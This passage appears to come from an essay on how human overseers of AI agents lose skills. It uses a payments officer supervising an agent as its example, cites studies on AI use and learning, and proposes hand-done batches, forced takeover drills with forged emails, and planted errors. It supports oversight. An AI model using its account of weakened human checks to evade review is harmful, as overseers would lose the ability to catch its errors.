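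Later research points in a similar direction but is not conclusive. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents raised productivity but harmed understanding. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Among users with no link to the main student programming competitions, those whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. The study did not find this pattern among users linked to competition teams. It suggests that competitions without AI select for people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it.

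This fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that results varied with how people used AI, though practice records can't establish what caused the difference. It also means a company can't tell from an officer's finished sheets how much the officer has learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same gap for society as a whole. Controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, while usage data cover many people but don't show what they learn. The paper argues that the evidence so far doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

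### Practising without the agent

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that employers rotate them between assisted and unassisted versions of it, partly so that someone in the workplace still understands the work. The proposals are sensible, but their effect on people who oversee AI agents is untested. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers on the colonoscopy study, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

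An officer who prepares every fifth batch by hand already gets 80 rows of practice a week. Nearly all of those rows will be routine, so the officer will seldom practise the skills a takeover needs, such as recognising a fraudulent request or sorting out a half-finished batch. To practise these, the company could run a forced takeover every few months on a copy of an old sheet. It could include a forged email and have the officer use the real stop button and look up how to ask the bank to recall a payment. New officers should prepare several whole sheets by hand before they start using the agent.

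This practice takes time, and some of it may preserve skills that nobody needs any more. Few people regret that accountants add up columns more slowly than they did before calculators. Similarly, it doesn't matter that the officer has become slow at typing amounts if the agent enters them reliably. The company also doesn't need an officer who can finish 400 rows by hand in an afternoon if it can pay its suppliers a day late when the agent breaks down.

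The argument is much weaker for skills that the officer uses to judge the agent's work. An officer who has forgotten what a supplier's genuine invoice looks like can't catch a forged one, even with a better stop button. The company could let that skill go only if something else caught forgeries at least as well, such as an independent check of every new account number with the supplier's bank. Before dropping a skill from the practice schedule, the company should identify which errors the officer uses it to catch, then plant some of those errors to find out who or what else would catch them.
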